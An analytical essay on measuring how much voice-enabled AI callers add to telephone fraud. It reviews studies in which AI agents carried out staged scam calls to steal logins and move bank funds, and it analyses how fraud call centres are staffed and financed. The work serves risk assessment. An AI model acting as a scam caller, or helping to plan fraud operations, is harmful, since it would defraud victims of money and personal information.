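# How much voice-enabled language models add to telephone fraud, and how to measure it

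## What uplift means when a language model can make phone calls

Telephone fraud is the use of phone calls to trick people into giving up money or information. Security researchers often call it vishing, short for voice phishing. Most of it takes one of a few forms. In bank or official impersonation, the caller poses as a bank's security staff, a tax office or the police, and asks for a payment, a password or a login code. In technical support fraud, the caller claims that something is wrong with the person's computer and charges for a repair it does not need. In investment fraud, which usually takes longer, the caller sells shares or cryptocurrency that do not exist, then asks for more money once the person has paid. In family emergency fraud, the caller causes panic by pretending to be a relative in trouble, or a lawyer or police officer acting for one. Software can now imitate the relative's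 voice.

People in the US reported losing $1.1 billion to phone call fraud in 2025, according to Federal Trade Commission figures cited in *Robocalls* (2026), a study of spam calls in different countries. Phone calls were the third most common way fraudsters made contact, after text messages and email, with 17% of reports. But they had the highest median loss of any contact method, at $1,835. The true total is presumably larger, since many victims never report the fraud.

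Fraudsters made telephone fraud a business with human callers and recorded messages, well before language models could talk. They could now use an AI caller, which is a language model that conducts the call in place of a human, listening and replying in speech in real time. The question is how much AI callers add to what fraud operations already achieve.

### How an AI caller works

Developers build these voice systems in two main ways. The older design is a cascade of separate programs. On each turn, one program detects that the person has stopped speaking, and a speech recogniser turns the speech into text. A language model then writes a reply based on that text, its instructions and the conversation so far, and a synthesiser speaks the reply. Each stage adds some delay, and a transcript drops much of what a voice carries, such as tone and hesitation. *Scalable Context Orchestration for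 Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) gives these as the reasons newer systems are moving to the other design, a single speech-to-speech model that takes in audio and produces audio.

Some speech-to-speech models are also full-duplex, meaning they process incoming speech while producing their own. Sweezy (2026) compared the older turn-by-turn systems to walkie-talkies in *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*. The difference is easy to hear on a phone call, because people interrupt each other and murmur "ok" while the other person is still talking.

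The two designs may have more in common than this suggests. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared speech models with cascades built on the same language model and found that, in most deployed uses, the speech models were in effect expensive cascades. They formed something close to a literal transcript internally, and their answers depended on it. They also coped worse with noise. Their advantages on clean audio reversed by up to 7.6% when the noise was as loud as the speech. Phone lines are often noisy, so a model that does well in a quiet demonstration may do less well on a real call.

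In either design, developers can connect the language model to other software so that it can look things up or operate a website during a conversation.

### Uplift depends on the baseline

Uplift is the difference between what a fraud operation achieves with a tool and what it would have achieved without it. The baseline is the same operation without the tool, using people, recorded calls and text tools instead.

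Neither "uplift" nor "baseline" has a settled meaning in research on AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because it presupposes an improvement, when a tool may also make no difference or make things worse. That objection is fair, so uplift here can be zero or negative. The same guidelines warn that researchers use "baseline" both for a measurement taken before people get a tool and for a comparison group that never gets it. Only the comparison group can show what the tool caused. Last year's fraud losses are therefore not a baseline for this year's, because losses might have risen anyway.

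In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) examined the "marginal risk" of openly released AI models, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models and older technologies such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including scams, and found that in most cases past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk of cyberattacks when AI plays no significant part, then estimates how much AI adds.

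For telephone fraud, a baseline with no AI is probably out of date, because a human caller can already use a text chatbot to draft or translate what to say. Researchers who study biological and chemical risks face a similar problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such studies, points out that search engines now have AI built in, so a control group with ordinary internet access is no longer cleanly "without AI". The uplift from any particular tool therefore changes as the baseline changes.

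This example, with invented figures, shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Suppose each kind of caller makes 1,000 calls that are answered, and victims who pay lose an average of $500. "Takings" means the money victims pay. The last two columns give the change if the operation replaces that kind of caller with an AI caller.

| Caller | Payments | Takings | Cost of calls | Profit | Uplift in takings | Uplift in profit |
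|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI caller | 4 | $2,000 | $300 | $1,700 | | |
| Skilled caller | 8 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | −$2,000 | −$300 |
| Novice | 3 | $1,500 | $1,000 | $500 | +$500 | +$1,200 |
| Recorded robocall | 0.4 | $200 | $20 | $180 | +$1,800 | +$1,520 |
| Human using text AI | 5 | $2,500 | $1,100 | $1,400 | −$500 | +$300 |

The AI caller is the same in every row, but its uplift in takings ranges from −$2,000 to +$1,800. An operation with skilled callers would do worse if it replaced them with the AI, so it would have no reason to switch. If it kept them, its uplift would be zero. An operation that relies on novices would more than triple its profit by switching.

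The comparison with robocalls also depends on what is held fixed. The table fixes the number of calls at 1,000, but recorded calls are so cheap that nobody who uses them would stop there. The $300 that the AI caller costs would pay for 15,000 recorded calls, which would bring in $3,000. On an equal budget, the AI caller's uplift in takings over robocalls is therefore minus $1,000, compared with plus $1,800 for an equal number of calls. Which comparison is right depends on whether the operation would first run out of money or of people to call. Robocallers do seem to make up for being less persuasive by placing more calls. *Robocalls* cites a monthly average of 2.56 billion such calls in the US, or about 7.5 per person.

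### Operators' profit and victims' losses

In the last row of the table, takings fall by $500 and profit rises by $300 when the operation replaces a person using a chatbot with an AI caller. The operation loses some payments but saves more in wages. So even when everyone agrees on the baseline, the AI caller's uplift is negative if measured by victims' total losses and positive if measured by the fraudsters' profit.

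It helps to write the two quantities out. Let N be the number of calls, p the chance that a call ends in a payment, v the average payment and c the cost of a call. Leaving aside fixed costs:

victims' losses = N × p × v

operators' profit = N × (p × v − c)

The cost of a call appears only in the second line. If c falls and nothing else changes, profit rises by the amount saved and victims lose the same amount as before. Suppose an AI caller is as convincing as the novices, getting 3 payments per 1,000 calls. The cost of those 1,000 calls falls from $1,000 to $300 and profit rises from $500 to $1,200, while losses stay at $1,500.

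Losses rise only if the operation expands, and cheaper calls can give it a reason to. A call is worth making when p × v exceeds c. Suppose the operation also has the phone numbers of 2,000 less promising people, who would each bring in 50 cents on average. It wouldn't call them at $1 a call, but it would at 30 cents, which would add $1,000 to victims' losses and $400 to its profit. Whether a real operation can expand like this depends on what else it is short of, such as contact details for possible victims or ways to move the money after victims pay.

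One operation's takings similarly differ from losses across society. Lower costs may bring in new fraudsters for whom calling people was not worthwhile before, which would push total losses above what one would estimate from any single operation's accounts. But some of the people an expanding operation reaches would have lost the same savings to a competitor.

An AI caller can change these quantities through three effects. The persuasion effect is the change in takings, through p and v, because calls are more or less convincing. The scale effect is the change in takings, through N, because the operation calls more people or calls them in more languages. The cost effect is the change in profit, through c, because each call costs less. A lower cost per call can also lead to more calls, so the effects are not fully independent. But they rest on different evidence, and we can infer little about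 one from a finding about another.

### Capability is not uplift

Much of the early concern about AI callers came from demonstrations that they could carry out scams at all. In the best-known demonstration, Fang, Bowman and Kang (*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, October 2024) connected GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, to a web browser and had it conduct staged scam calls. They chose five types: a bank transfer, a cryptocurrency transfer, the theft of Gmail login details, the theft of Instagram login details, and a fake tax official who demands gift cards. They ran each type five times and checked on the real websites whether the attempt had worked, which for the bank transfer meant that money had moved.

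The agents succeeded in 36% of the runs overall, and success rates ranged from 20% for the bank transfer and fake tax official scams to 60% for the Gmail scam. Successful calls took about one to three minutes, and the bank transfer required 26 actions on the bank's website. In many of the scams, most failures came from transcription errors, such as a misheard password, although the complexity of the bank's site also caused errors. Each success cost under $0.75 on average, but the bank transfer cost $2.51.

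The 36% success rate comes from only 25 runs, five of each type, of which 9 succeeded. A conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 55%. The bank transfer figures come from a single successful call. The costs cover only the runs that worked. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones of the same type, the average cost per success rises to about $1.80 overall and to more than $12 for the bank transfer, which would still be small compared with what a victim might lose.

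A bigger limitation, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge, is that they did not test persuasion. A researcher played a credulous victim who handed over passwords and codes when asked. The 36% is therefore the share of calls in which the software completed the steps once the victim had agreed to everything, not the share of people who would fall for such a call.

The study also had no baseline of human callers attempting the same tasks with the same cooperative victim. A person would presumably fail much less often than the 2024 agent, which failed 64% of the time. The agent's uplift per call relative to a human caller was therefore probably negative, even though it demonstrated a real capability. Any case for positive uplift at that time had to rest on cost or scale, and the study provides only a rough figure for cost.

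Voice models have improved a lot since then. OpenAI brought GPT-Live, a full-duplex model, to ChatGPT users in July 2026. In September it opened the model to outside developers, with custom voices and support for phone lines, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. The model can pass harder reasoning, and actions such as lookups, to other models and tools. Google followed on December 2 with Gemini 4 Live, for conversation, and Gemini 4 Live Translate. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) advertises faster audio and more than 2,000 voices. Gemini 4 Live starts to respond in 0.39 seconds, and Gemini 4 Live Translate covers over 70 languages, according to ITmedia NEWS's *Google、音声対話モデル「Gemini 4 Live」発表 応答開始まで0.39秒に 70以上の言語の同時通訳モデルも* (2026).

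Response times like these are probably shorter than the wait a person on the phone would experience. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, measured the wait from the listener's side for three agents that negotiate freight rates. They played recordings of one speaker to GPT-Live and to two cascades, in phone-quality audio but without a real phone network. OpenAI's published figure for GPT-Live is 0.8 seconds, and by the model's own timestamps it began to answer that quickly. But the listener waited a median of 2.4 seconds, mostly because the audio had to travel to OpenAI's service and back. The cascades took 2.6 and 3.1 seconds. All three were noticeably slow compared with human conversation, where the most common gap is under 0.2 seconds.

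GPT-Live, the newer design, got 2.9% of spoken amounts wrong, compared with about 13% for the cascades. The cascades also handled interruptions badly on their default settings. When the other party said "ok" while the agent was still talking, the cascades recorded a deal in 5 of 30 calls, and GPT-Live in none of 15. The 2024 agents failed most often because they misheard, so repeating that experiment today would probably give a much higher success rate.

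Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, come closer to measuring uplift than a test of capability alone would, because they compare AI callers with human ones on both persuasion and cost. They conclude that the main risk at present comes from the economics of automation, not from superhuman persuasion. They estimate that voice phishing by human callers loses money at US wages, while several AI models would make it profitable. This result depends on comparing the AI with a caller who earns a US wage. The same AI would save much less if it replaced a caller who earns a fraction of that.

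## How telephone fraud operations are organised, staffed and paid

Many of the people who make fraudulent calls work in an office, with sales targets, team leaders and a human resources department. The most detailed evidence about such offices comes from Scam Empire, a 2025 investigation by Swedish Television, the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) and 32 other media organisations. An anonymous source gave Swedish Television 1.9 terabytes of internal files from two groups of call centres that sold fake investments. One is the AK Group in Tbilisi, Georgia. The other is larger, seems to take orders from managers near Tel Aviv, and has had offices in Israel, Bulgaria, Ukraine, Spain and Cyprus.

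*Scam Empire FAQ*, by Qurium, a digital forensics organisation that worked on the leak, describes the two groups as completely separate. Yet they used similar scripts and training materials and some of the same suppliers, possibly because they have a common origin. *Scammers' paradise* (2026), a report on scam centres in the former Soviet Union by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), traces part of the industry to Israeli firms that sold "binary options", an often fraudulent form of betting on prices. Israel banned their sale to customers overseas in 2017. Some of the firms moved to Georgia and Ukraine, where local operators probably learned from them.

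### From an advert to a "recovery" call

The process begins with an advert on social media, often with a faked celebrity endorsement. When someone clicks on it and leaves a name and phone number, a marketer passes these details to the call centre as a "lead". The victim has therefore usually asked for the first call, unlike someone who gets a robocall or a call from a fake bank.

A junior agent on the conversion desk phones back within a day, and sometimes within minutes, according to Qurium's *The Milking*. The agent follows a script, finds out the person's age and wealth, checks identity documents and helps with a first deposit, typically $250. About 7% of leads make this deposit.

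The retention desk takes over the next day. Its agents pose as personal trading advisers, and many stay in contact with a victim for six months or more, chatting about family and work between requests for larger deposits. A website shows the victim fake profits. When the victim tries to withdraw them, the agent invents fees that the victim must pay first.

The Irish Times used recorded calls to trace one case. A diplomat in Dublin clicked on an advert in July 2023 and paid the Georgian group €250. He had paid €8,120 by the end of the month and €31,058 by December. When he asked for his money back, the agents demanded another €3,970 in fees. He refused, and after a further demand he mostly stopped answering the phone. By then he had spent more than 25 hours talking to them in more than 120 calls.

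In August 2024 a man who claimed to work for a financial services agency called the diplomat and offered to get all his money back. The diplomat hung up. The call had come from the same office in Tbilisi. This "recovery" call is the last stage of the fraud, in which agents pose as police, regulators or lawyers and ask for an advance payment. The AK Group also made such calls to people whom other call centres had defrauded. Qurium doubts that these calls bring in much, because the victims have little money left and are more suspicious.

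Most retention agents are in their twenties and seem to know nothing about trading before they start. A new agent gets help from a "whisperer", a senior colleague who listens to the call, can see the screen and supplies lines for the agent to repeat word for word. The baseline should include this help, because the victim may already be hearing an experienced fraudster's words in a beginner's voice. Replacing the whisperer with a text chatbot would free up senior staff but might not make the calls more convincing.

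### Leads, calls and takings

The figures below come from the leak, except for the last three rows, which are calculated from the others. The calculations assume that the staff numbers, which Qurium gives for a single month, are typical of the whole period.

| | Georgian group | Israeli/European group |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May 2022 to February 2025 | January 2021 to December 2024 |
| Staff, including back office | about 85 | at least 480 |
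| People who paid | 6,179 | nearly 27,000 |
| Takings | $35.3 million | $247 million |
| Takings per person who paid | $5,700 | $9,100 |
| Takings per employee per month | $12,000 | $11,000 |
| First deposits of $250, as a share of takings | 4% | 3% |

The two groups together took about $282 million from some 33,000 people, slightly more than the investigation's headline figures of "at least" $275 million and 32,000 people.

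The last row is probably the most important for uplift, because nearly all the money came from later payments, which the retention desk obtains. The Guardian's *Deepfakes, cash and crypto* (2025) reports that in February 2024 one team of seven retention agents in Tbilisi had a target of $420,000, or $60,000 each. The group took in about $1 million in an average month, so its managers wanted seven of the 85 staff to bring in about 40% of that. The team's leader feared they would miss the target. About 2,000 of the 6,179 victims paid the largest sums, and many of the others dropped out after the first deposit.

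An AI caller that worked only the conversion desk would therefore bring in little money itself. Its value would depend on whether the retention desk could handle the extra depositors, and whether those depositors were as willing to keep paying as the ones human agents recruit.

The operation also pays far more for a new depositor than the first deposit is worth. Qurium (2025) found that the Israeli/European group paid its marketers roughly $1,000 for each person who made a first deposit. The price varied with the wealth of the person's country, for example $1,250 for Spain and $1,350 for Canada. The Guardian reports a range of $500 to $1,750 in the Georgian files. The Irish Times gives the price of an Irish lead as just over €1,100, but according to the other two accounts, the marketer earns this only if the lead deposits money. A typical victim costs the group about $750 more than the first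 deposit brings in, so the group loses money until the retention desk obtains more. In return, the marketers bear much of the risk that people sign up and never pay, though the call centre still has to phone them.

These figures are reasonably consistent. At $1,000 each, 27,000 depositors would cost $27 million, or 11% of the group's takings. Qurium estimates from the payment records that at least 10% of takings went to marketing. It also counts at least $11 million paid to marketers in one 12-month period. That is 18% of the group's average annual takings, although that period may have been busier than average.

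In the notation used earlier, p is now the chance that a lead makes a first deposit and v is everything a depositor goes on to pay. For the larger group, p is 7% and v is about $9,100, so a lead brings in $640 on average and costs $70 in marketing. The invented AI caller in the earlier table brought in $2 per answered call, which is not directly comparable because a lead takes many calls. However, the Georgian group kept recordings of more than a million calls, about 160 for each person who paid, and it took in roughly $35 per call. Cheap calls matter much less to an operation like this than to one that dials numbers at random.

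The largest individual loss the Guardian found was £162,000. The victim, a former employee of the London Stock Exchange, spent more than 135 hours on the phone over more than 300 calls. He lost about £1,200 per hour of calls, so the wages of the agents who talked to him were small by comparison. Most of the labour cost presumably comes from the 13 in 14 leads who answer some calls but never pay.

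The leak has gaps that affect these calculations. The recordings total just over 20,000 hours, or only about seven hours per employee per month, so either the staff spent very little time in conversation or the archive is incomplete. Reporters had only a few hundred recorded calls from the larger group, so most of what they know about how agents talk to victims comes from Tbilisi. The public doesn't know how the source chose the files. Both groups were successful enough to run for years, so they probably took in more per employee than a typical centre.

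The leak does not show the groups' profits either. Qurium writes that victims withdrew only 2% of their deposits and that the other 98% is "pure profit", but marketing alone took at least 10%, and the groups also paid for wages, offices and the firms that moved the money. Still, the claim that these were frauds seems solid. Reporters found 206 people listed as investors who said they had been scammed, with confirmed losses of over $20 million.

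Court files have a different weakness, in that they count only the victims whom investigators identify. GI-TOC describes Morgan Limited, which several sources called one of the largest scam call centres in Georgia. The official investigation found that the company took €5.05 million between 2019 and 2021, all from citizens of Germany, Slovenia and Slovakia. One German victim lost €2.08 million of that, or 41%. The company also targeted people in other countries, so the true total is probably much higher. An estimate of takings per caller based on this file would therefore be far too low. An estimate of the average loss could be too high, since people who lose large sums are presumably more likely to go to the police than people who lose €250.

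### Wages and commission

The table below shows what staff reportedly earn. The Indian figures come from *Scoping Study on Fraud Centres* (Button, Gilmour and colleagues, 2024), a study for the UK government based on earlier research and interviews with fraudsters, police and others in Ghana, India and Nigeria. The rest are from GI-TOC.

| Staff | Reported pay | Average local wage |
|---|---|---|
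| Georgia, conversion desk, 2023 | $1,400 to $1,800 a month | $580 |
| Georgia, company managers, 2023 | $3,600 a month | $580 |
| Georgia, best performers | up to $20,000 a month | $580 |
| Moscow | $950 to $2,100 a month, plus bonuses that can double it | $2,000 |
| India | usually 5–10% of what they take from victims, sometimes 30–40% | |

These figures come from very few people. Those for the Georgian conversion desk come from employees of one centre, and those for Moscow from one former employee. For the Georgian retention desk, GI-TOC gives the highest single payments that two employees received, about $30,000 and $37,000. The leaked files support the general picture, at least for the highest earners, since the Irish Times found that some AK Group staff earned more than €17,000 a month.

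Even so, callers outside rich countries can be a real expense. A Georgian conversion agent earns about three times the national average wage, or roughly $8 to $10 an hour for a 40-hour week. This is presumably less than a US call centre pays, but replacing the agent with an AI caller would still save a noticeable amount.

The Georgian group took about $12,000 a month per employee, and a conversion agent's pay is 12% to 15% of that. If an operation replaced an employee who brought in the average amount with software that cost nothing, it would gain only if the takings from that job fell by less than roughly 12% to 15%. The margin would be wider for the best-paid retention agents, but their persuasiveness is also the hardest to replace.

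If an Indian caller is paid almost entirely on commission, at 5% to 10% of what victims pay, the operation spends almost nothing on wages for failed calls, and an AI caller can save it at most that 5% to 10%. Button and colleagues report one scheme in which a worker received $60 for taking more than $1,000 on a call. The bosses keep most of the rest. In one case a caller made one rupee for every dollar he stole, a little over 1%, while a scam boss could make around £240,000 a month.

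The finances of the Indian centres remain unclear. Button and colleagues cite an analysis in which a successful technical support call brings in a median of £200 and a centre needs a 15% success rate to be profitable. Researchers have measured success rates of only 1% to 2%. A break-even rate of 15% would also mean that each call costs £30, which is hard to believe if the main expense is a young Indian worker's time. The cost of getting victims on the phone may explain some of the gap. A few very large payments may also raise the average above the median, as they would in the Georgian data, where most of the money comes after the first $250. Button and colleagues conclude that the question needs more research, and until it is answered, any estimate of what AI callers would save such centres is fairly speculative.

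### Recruitment, training and turnover

Some recruits do not know that the job is fraud. In India, recruitment agencies place people in scam centres for a commission, and both the agencies and the centres present the work as legitimate. Button and colleagues found that most recruits discover the truth quickly, usually during training, and that some then leave. Former employees of the centres in the Scam Empire files gave similar accounts. These centres also made applicants take a polygraph test to catch anyone connected with the police.

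In Georgia, journalists' undercover investigations have made recruitment more discreet. GI-TOC reports that centres there used to advertise on job websites and social media but now mostly hire through friends. Many employees are students who speak foreign languages.

Training is short but organised. The leaked files include manuals and courses that last several days, and senior staff from Israel travelled to the other offices to teach them. New agents in Tbilisi practised through role-play, including how to answer objections, before they spoke to a real person. Supervisors then recorded agents' calls and screens, which produced the million recordings that were later leaked. They also counted the minutes agents spent on each client and ranked the agents on a leaderboard. The best won cash, watches or cars.

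Little of this fraud requires advanced technology. *India's call-center frauds* (2026) draws on interviews and earlier literature to examine how the Indian centres work. Its lead author, Paul Gilmour, told the University of Portsmouth (2026) that most of the fraud relies on simple tools, remote access to victims' computers and manipulation, and that callers do little to disguise their accents. Gilmour also worked on the 2024 study, and the Home Office funded both through the same consultancy. The two studies may well share interviews, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

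The languages that staff speak limit whom a centre can call. The AK Group had separate desks for English, German, Spanish and Russian. A centre in Belgrade that the Irish Times also investigated had an English desk for Ireland, the UK and Canada, and a French desk for France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Some operations recruit abroad for the languages they lack. When Armenian police closed two call centres in Yerevan in February 2025, the 41 people they arrested included citizens of Georgia, Iran, Syria and Lebanon. Indian centres that call English-speaking countries prefer to hire women from India's north-east, because they tend to speak better English.

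A centre may also avoid a country for reasons other than language, such as fear of its police. The Georgian group told its agents to avoid Americans, apparently because US investigators are good at tracing money across borders. Qurium lists Germany as off-limits too, although the group had a German desk, which could have served Austria and Switzerland. GI-TOC heard both that Georgian centres avoid Germans and that Germany was their most lucrative market, and doubts that they apply such rules strictly. Where a centre does avoid a country for fear of its police, an AI caller that speaks the language would make no difference.

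How long staff stay varies a lot from place to place. One journalist told GI-TOC that Georgian staff who get over their moral doubts stay for up to six years. They can usually leave when they like, and one woman moved to a rival after the two companies bid against each other for her. In Ukraine, many recruits quit when they find the promised bonuses hard to reach, while bosses use threats to keep the successful ones. One report on an Indian centre put the average stay at two months. Some Indian employers pay commission ten days after salary, so that workers lose one or the other whenever they leave. Some managers there have reportedly hit staff or refused to let them go home.

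In Tbilisi, an AI might replace a caller with years of practice, while in an Indian centre it might replace one with only a month or two.

Whole teams also seem able to start again quickly. Georgian authorities froze six people's assets after the leak became public in March 2025, but many of the AK Group's staff were back at work within a month, according to the Irish Times. JAMnews' *Georgian scam call centres* reports that another outlet, Monitor, watched a new address in Tbilisi for six months and saw several of the same people there.

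### From lone fraudsters to forced labour

The AK Group is large by Georgian standards. A lawyer in Tbilisi told GI-TOC that the city had 50 to 100 scam call centres, most with five to ten staff, while a journalist thought there were hundreds of centres. Large centres in Ukraine employ 250 to 300 people. Indian centres employ anywhere from a handful of people to more than 300, and have tended to become smaller because the police disrupted the bigger ones. In the most extreme case, callers in Ahmedabad worked on smartphones in moving cars. Former employees often set up their own centres, since the equipment is simple and they already know lead sellers and money launderers.

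*Evolutionary fraud, the global scamming ecosystem and a typology of actors* (Button, Lazarus and colleagues, 2026) sorts operations by size, from sole traders to large enterprises. The researchers drew on public cases and built a database of 97 fraudsters from Nigeria, Ghana and India. The largest operations have call centres of 10 to 200 people, according to a University of Portsmouth summary (March 2026). That range describes only the cases the researchers found, and the examples from Ukraine and India show that some centres are bigger. The database probably also over-represents people who got caught. It covers more than telephone fraud, because fraudsters in Nigeria and Ghana mostly work online, for example in romance scams.

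An operation's size is a poor guide to how much damage it does, as GI-TOC (2026) argues in a separate March report on scam centres worldwide. Some centres occupy flats, hotel rooms or prisons, and a small one may belong to a larger network that spreads its staff over many sites. The relevant unit for estimating uplift is the whole network, because a centre with five callers may depend on marketers, trainers and payment firms that also serve a hundred others.

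The same report estimates that criminals have trafficked 300,000 people into scam compounds in South East Asia alone. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, give the most detailed account of how such compounds divide labour. They interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 held more senior or specialised roles, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The compounds specialise in "romance-baiting", in which workers befriend someone online over weeks or months and then steer them towards a fake investment.

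Gressel and colleagues worked out the roles of about 300 staff in one division in Myanmar, using survivors' floor plans and staffing data that human resources personnel confirmed. They found that 87% made first contact with victims and built their trust. The other 13% persuaded victims to hand over large sums, ran the technology, laundered the money and managed everyone else. Junior workers had to pass victims on as soon as they had won their trust. They worked from detailed playbooks, so people with no experience could start quickly. Managers threatened violence against workers who missed their quotas.

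The 87% figure comes from one division of one company, and that division did almost all of its work by text message. The figure is striking because the paper's abstract applies it to "scam labor" in general and describes the work as "readily susceptible to automation". Insiders did tell the researchers that they already used language models.

The number should not be applied to telephone fraud, for two reasons. The first is that a worker in a compound can keep dozens of text conversations going at once, but someone on the phone can talk to only one person at a time, so a phone operation needs more staff for the same amount of conversation and probably splits them differently between desks. The second is that the order of events differs. In Myanmar, junior staff built up trust for weeks before anyone asked for serious money. In Tbilisi, the junior desk obtained $250 after a short acquaintance,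 and better-paid agents then spent a long time gaining the victim's trust while they took the savings. Patient, friendly conversation looks like the easiest part of the Myanmar work to automate, but in Tbilisi it is the job of the most valuable employees.

Interviews with survivors also have gaps. Gressel and colleagues recruited people through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, and included only those who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part. Workers still inside the compounds, and those who stayed by choice, are therefore probably missing. Low-level workers can describe quotas and punishments in detail, but most would not have seen how much money came in because they had to hand victims over before the final stage. The interviews contain nothing comparable to the Georgian group's financial accounts.

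A compound that uses forced labour still has to pay for food, beds, guards and protection from local officials, so AI callers could save it money even if it pays no wages. A building with hundreds of captives also attracts police raids. Gressel and colleagues describe the compound model as expensive for these reasons. If compounds moved from text to phone calls, their savings from AI would depend mostly on these costs, for which nobody has published reliable figures.

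## Which stage limits how much an operation can take

A phone fraud operation needs leads, enough calling hours to work through them, and skilled closers, like the agents on the retention desk, who can obtain large payments. It also needs cash-out, which means moving victims' money through accounts, payment firms, couriers or cryptocurrency until the operation can use it. An AI caller supplies calling hours and perhaps some of the closers' skill, so it will raise takings substantially only if the operation is short of either.

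A simple model gives each stage a capacity, measured as the monthly takings it could support if every other stage were unlimited. Actual takings are the smallest of these capacities:

takings = min(leads, calling hours, closers, cash-out)

The stage with the smallest capacity is the bottleneck. Suppose an operation buys 2,000 leads a month, 5% of them make a first deposit, and each depositor goes on to pay $5,000 on average. The leads can bring in $500,000. Each lead needs an hour of calling, and the junior staff can work 3,000 hours, which is enough for $750,000. Ten closers can each take on 12 new depositors a month, worth $600,000 in total. The payment channels can move $650,000 before banks shut them down. The table shows, in thousands of dollars a month, what happens as the operation doubles one stage after another.

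| | Leads | Calling hours | Closers | Cash-out | Takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 750 | 600 | 650 | 500 |
| Calling hours doubled | 500 | 1,500 | 600 | 650 | 500 |
| Leads doubled too | 1,000 | 1,500 | 600 | 650 | 600 |
| Closers doubled too | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 650 | 650 |

Doubling calling hours does not raise takings, because the staff were already calling every lead. Doubling the leads as well raises takings by only 20%, because the closers run out of time. If the operation also doubles the closers' hours, takings are 30% above their original level and the fourth stage, cash-out, becomes the limit.

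Because leads are the bottleneck here, an AI caller with unlimited hours would have no scale effect, though it could still save wages. It could also have a persuasion effect. If 6% of leads made a deposit instead of 5%, takings from the same leads would rise by 20%, to $600,000.

The model is too rigid in some ways. Staff with spare hours can call reluctant leads again, so one stage can partly make up for another. Managers can also buy more of whatever they lack, and presumably wouldn't pay for 1,000 idle hours for long. Over a year or two, the cost of expanding each stage may limit an operation more than any fixed capacity does. If so, the effect of an AI caller would depend on how much of the total cost it can remove.

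### The share of cost that automation can remove

If conversation makes up a share s of an operation's costs, an AI caller that did all of it for free would cut total cost to 1 − s of its original level. If the AI cost a fraction r of the labour it replaced, total cost would fall to 1 − s(1 − r) of that level. The same arithmetic underlies Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up.

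An operation could spend the savings on growth. If it could expand every stage at the same unit cost, and new leads were as good as the old ones, the original budget would support at most 1/(1 − s) times the original output.

| Conversation as a share of cost | Cost remaining if the AI is free | Output on the same budget, AI free | Output on the same budget, AI at a quarter of the labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|
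| 10% | 90% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 30% | 70% | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 87% | 13% | 7.7 times | 2.9 times |

When conversation takes up a small share of an operation's budget, it hardly matters how cheap the AI is. An operation that spends 10% of its budget on conversation gains about as much from an AI at a quarter of the price as from a free one.

### Does automating most of the staff multiply fraud?

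A common argument is that most scam labour is scripted conversation, so automation will multiply fraud. The usual evidence is Gressel and colleagues' finding that 87% of the staff in the Myanmar division they mapped did such work. The conclusion follows only if a language model can do the work, the work accounts for most of the cost, a lack of conversation is what limits takings, and the other stages can grow.

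Insiders told the researchers about automated first contact, but not about a fully automated trust-building stage. Even if a model can do the work, headcount is a poor guide to cost because junior staff earn less. If 87 workers each cost $500 a month and 13 senior staff each cost $5,000, the 87 account for 40% of the wage bill. If wages are half of all costs, the 87 account for 20% of the total, and replacing them with free software would let the same budget support 1.25 times the output, well short of the 7.7 times in the table.

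Automation may even raise costs. Insiders said in late 2024 and 2025 that cost was the main barrier to automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. But Gressel and colleagues expected model prices to keep falling.

A call centre's staff list also leaves out everyone the operation pays but does not employ, such as marketers and payment firms. In the Scam Empire leak, marketers received at least a tenth of the larger group's takings, and outside payment firms charged a similar or larger share of the money they moved.

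There is also no good way to divide an operation's takings among its stages when every stage is necessary. In the leaked operations, the conversion desk itself brought in very little of the takings, but the closers would have had nobody to call without it. It is more useful to estimate how much takings would rise if one stage had a little more capacity, and that depends on which stage is limiting the operation.

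Some evidence suggests that the compounds have limited capacity for conversation. Gressel and colleagues found that workers screen people early and drop those who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply, because building trust takes so much labour. If conversation cost nothing, a compound could pursue the people it now drops, but it expects those people to pay the least. Suppose it now pursues only the best 20% of its contacts, who hold 70% of the money it could obtain. Pursuing everyone would take five times as many conversations but bring in only about 1.4 times as much money.

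Even that increase would require more closers. Insiders in every part of the study said syndicates leave the final stage to their most skilled people, because a mistake there can waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect humans to keep this job as the earlier stages become automated.

Defenders of the headcount argument can reply that even unpaid workers bring the costs of recruitment, housing, guards and raids. The 87% figure is a better guide to these costs than to wages, because a bed costs the same for any worker. Suppose a 300-person compound expects a raid every five years and loses $3 million each time. The expected loss is $50,000 a month, or about $170 per worker, which could exceed what a trafficked worker is paid.

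This reply has merit, and compounds could save a substantial amount, but some of their overhead would remain. GI-TOC lists political protection among six factors that allow scam centres to grow, and officials who take bribes to ignore 300 workers might not charge much less to ignore 40. Even with lower costs, fraud would multiply only if the operation could collect several times as much money.

### Payment firms, mules and couriers

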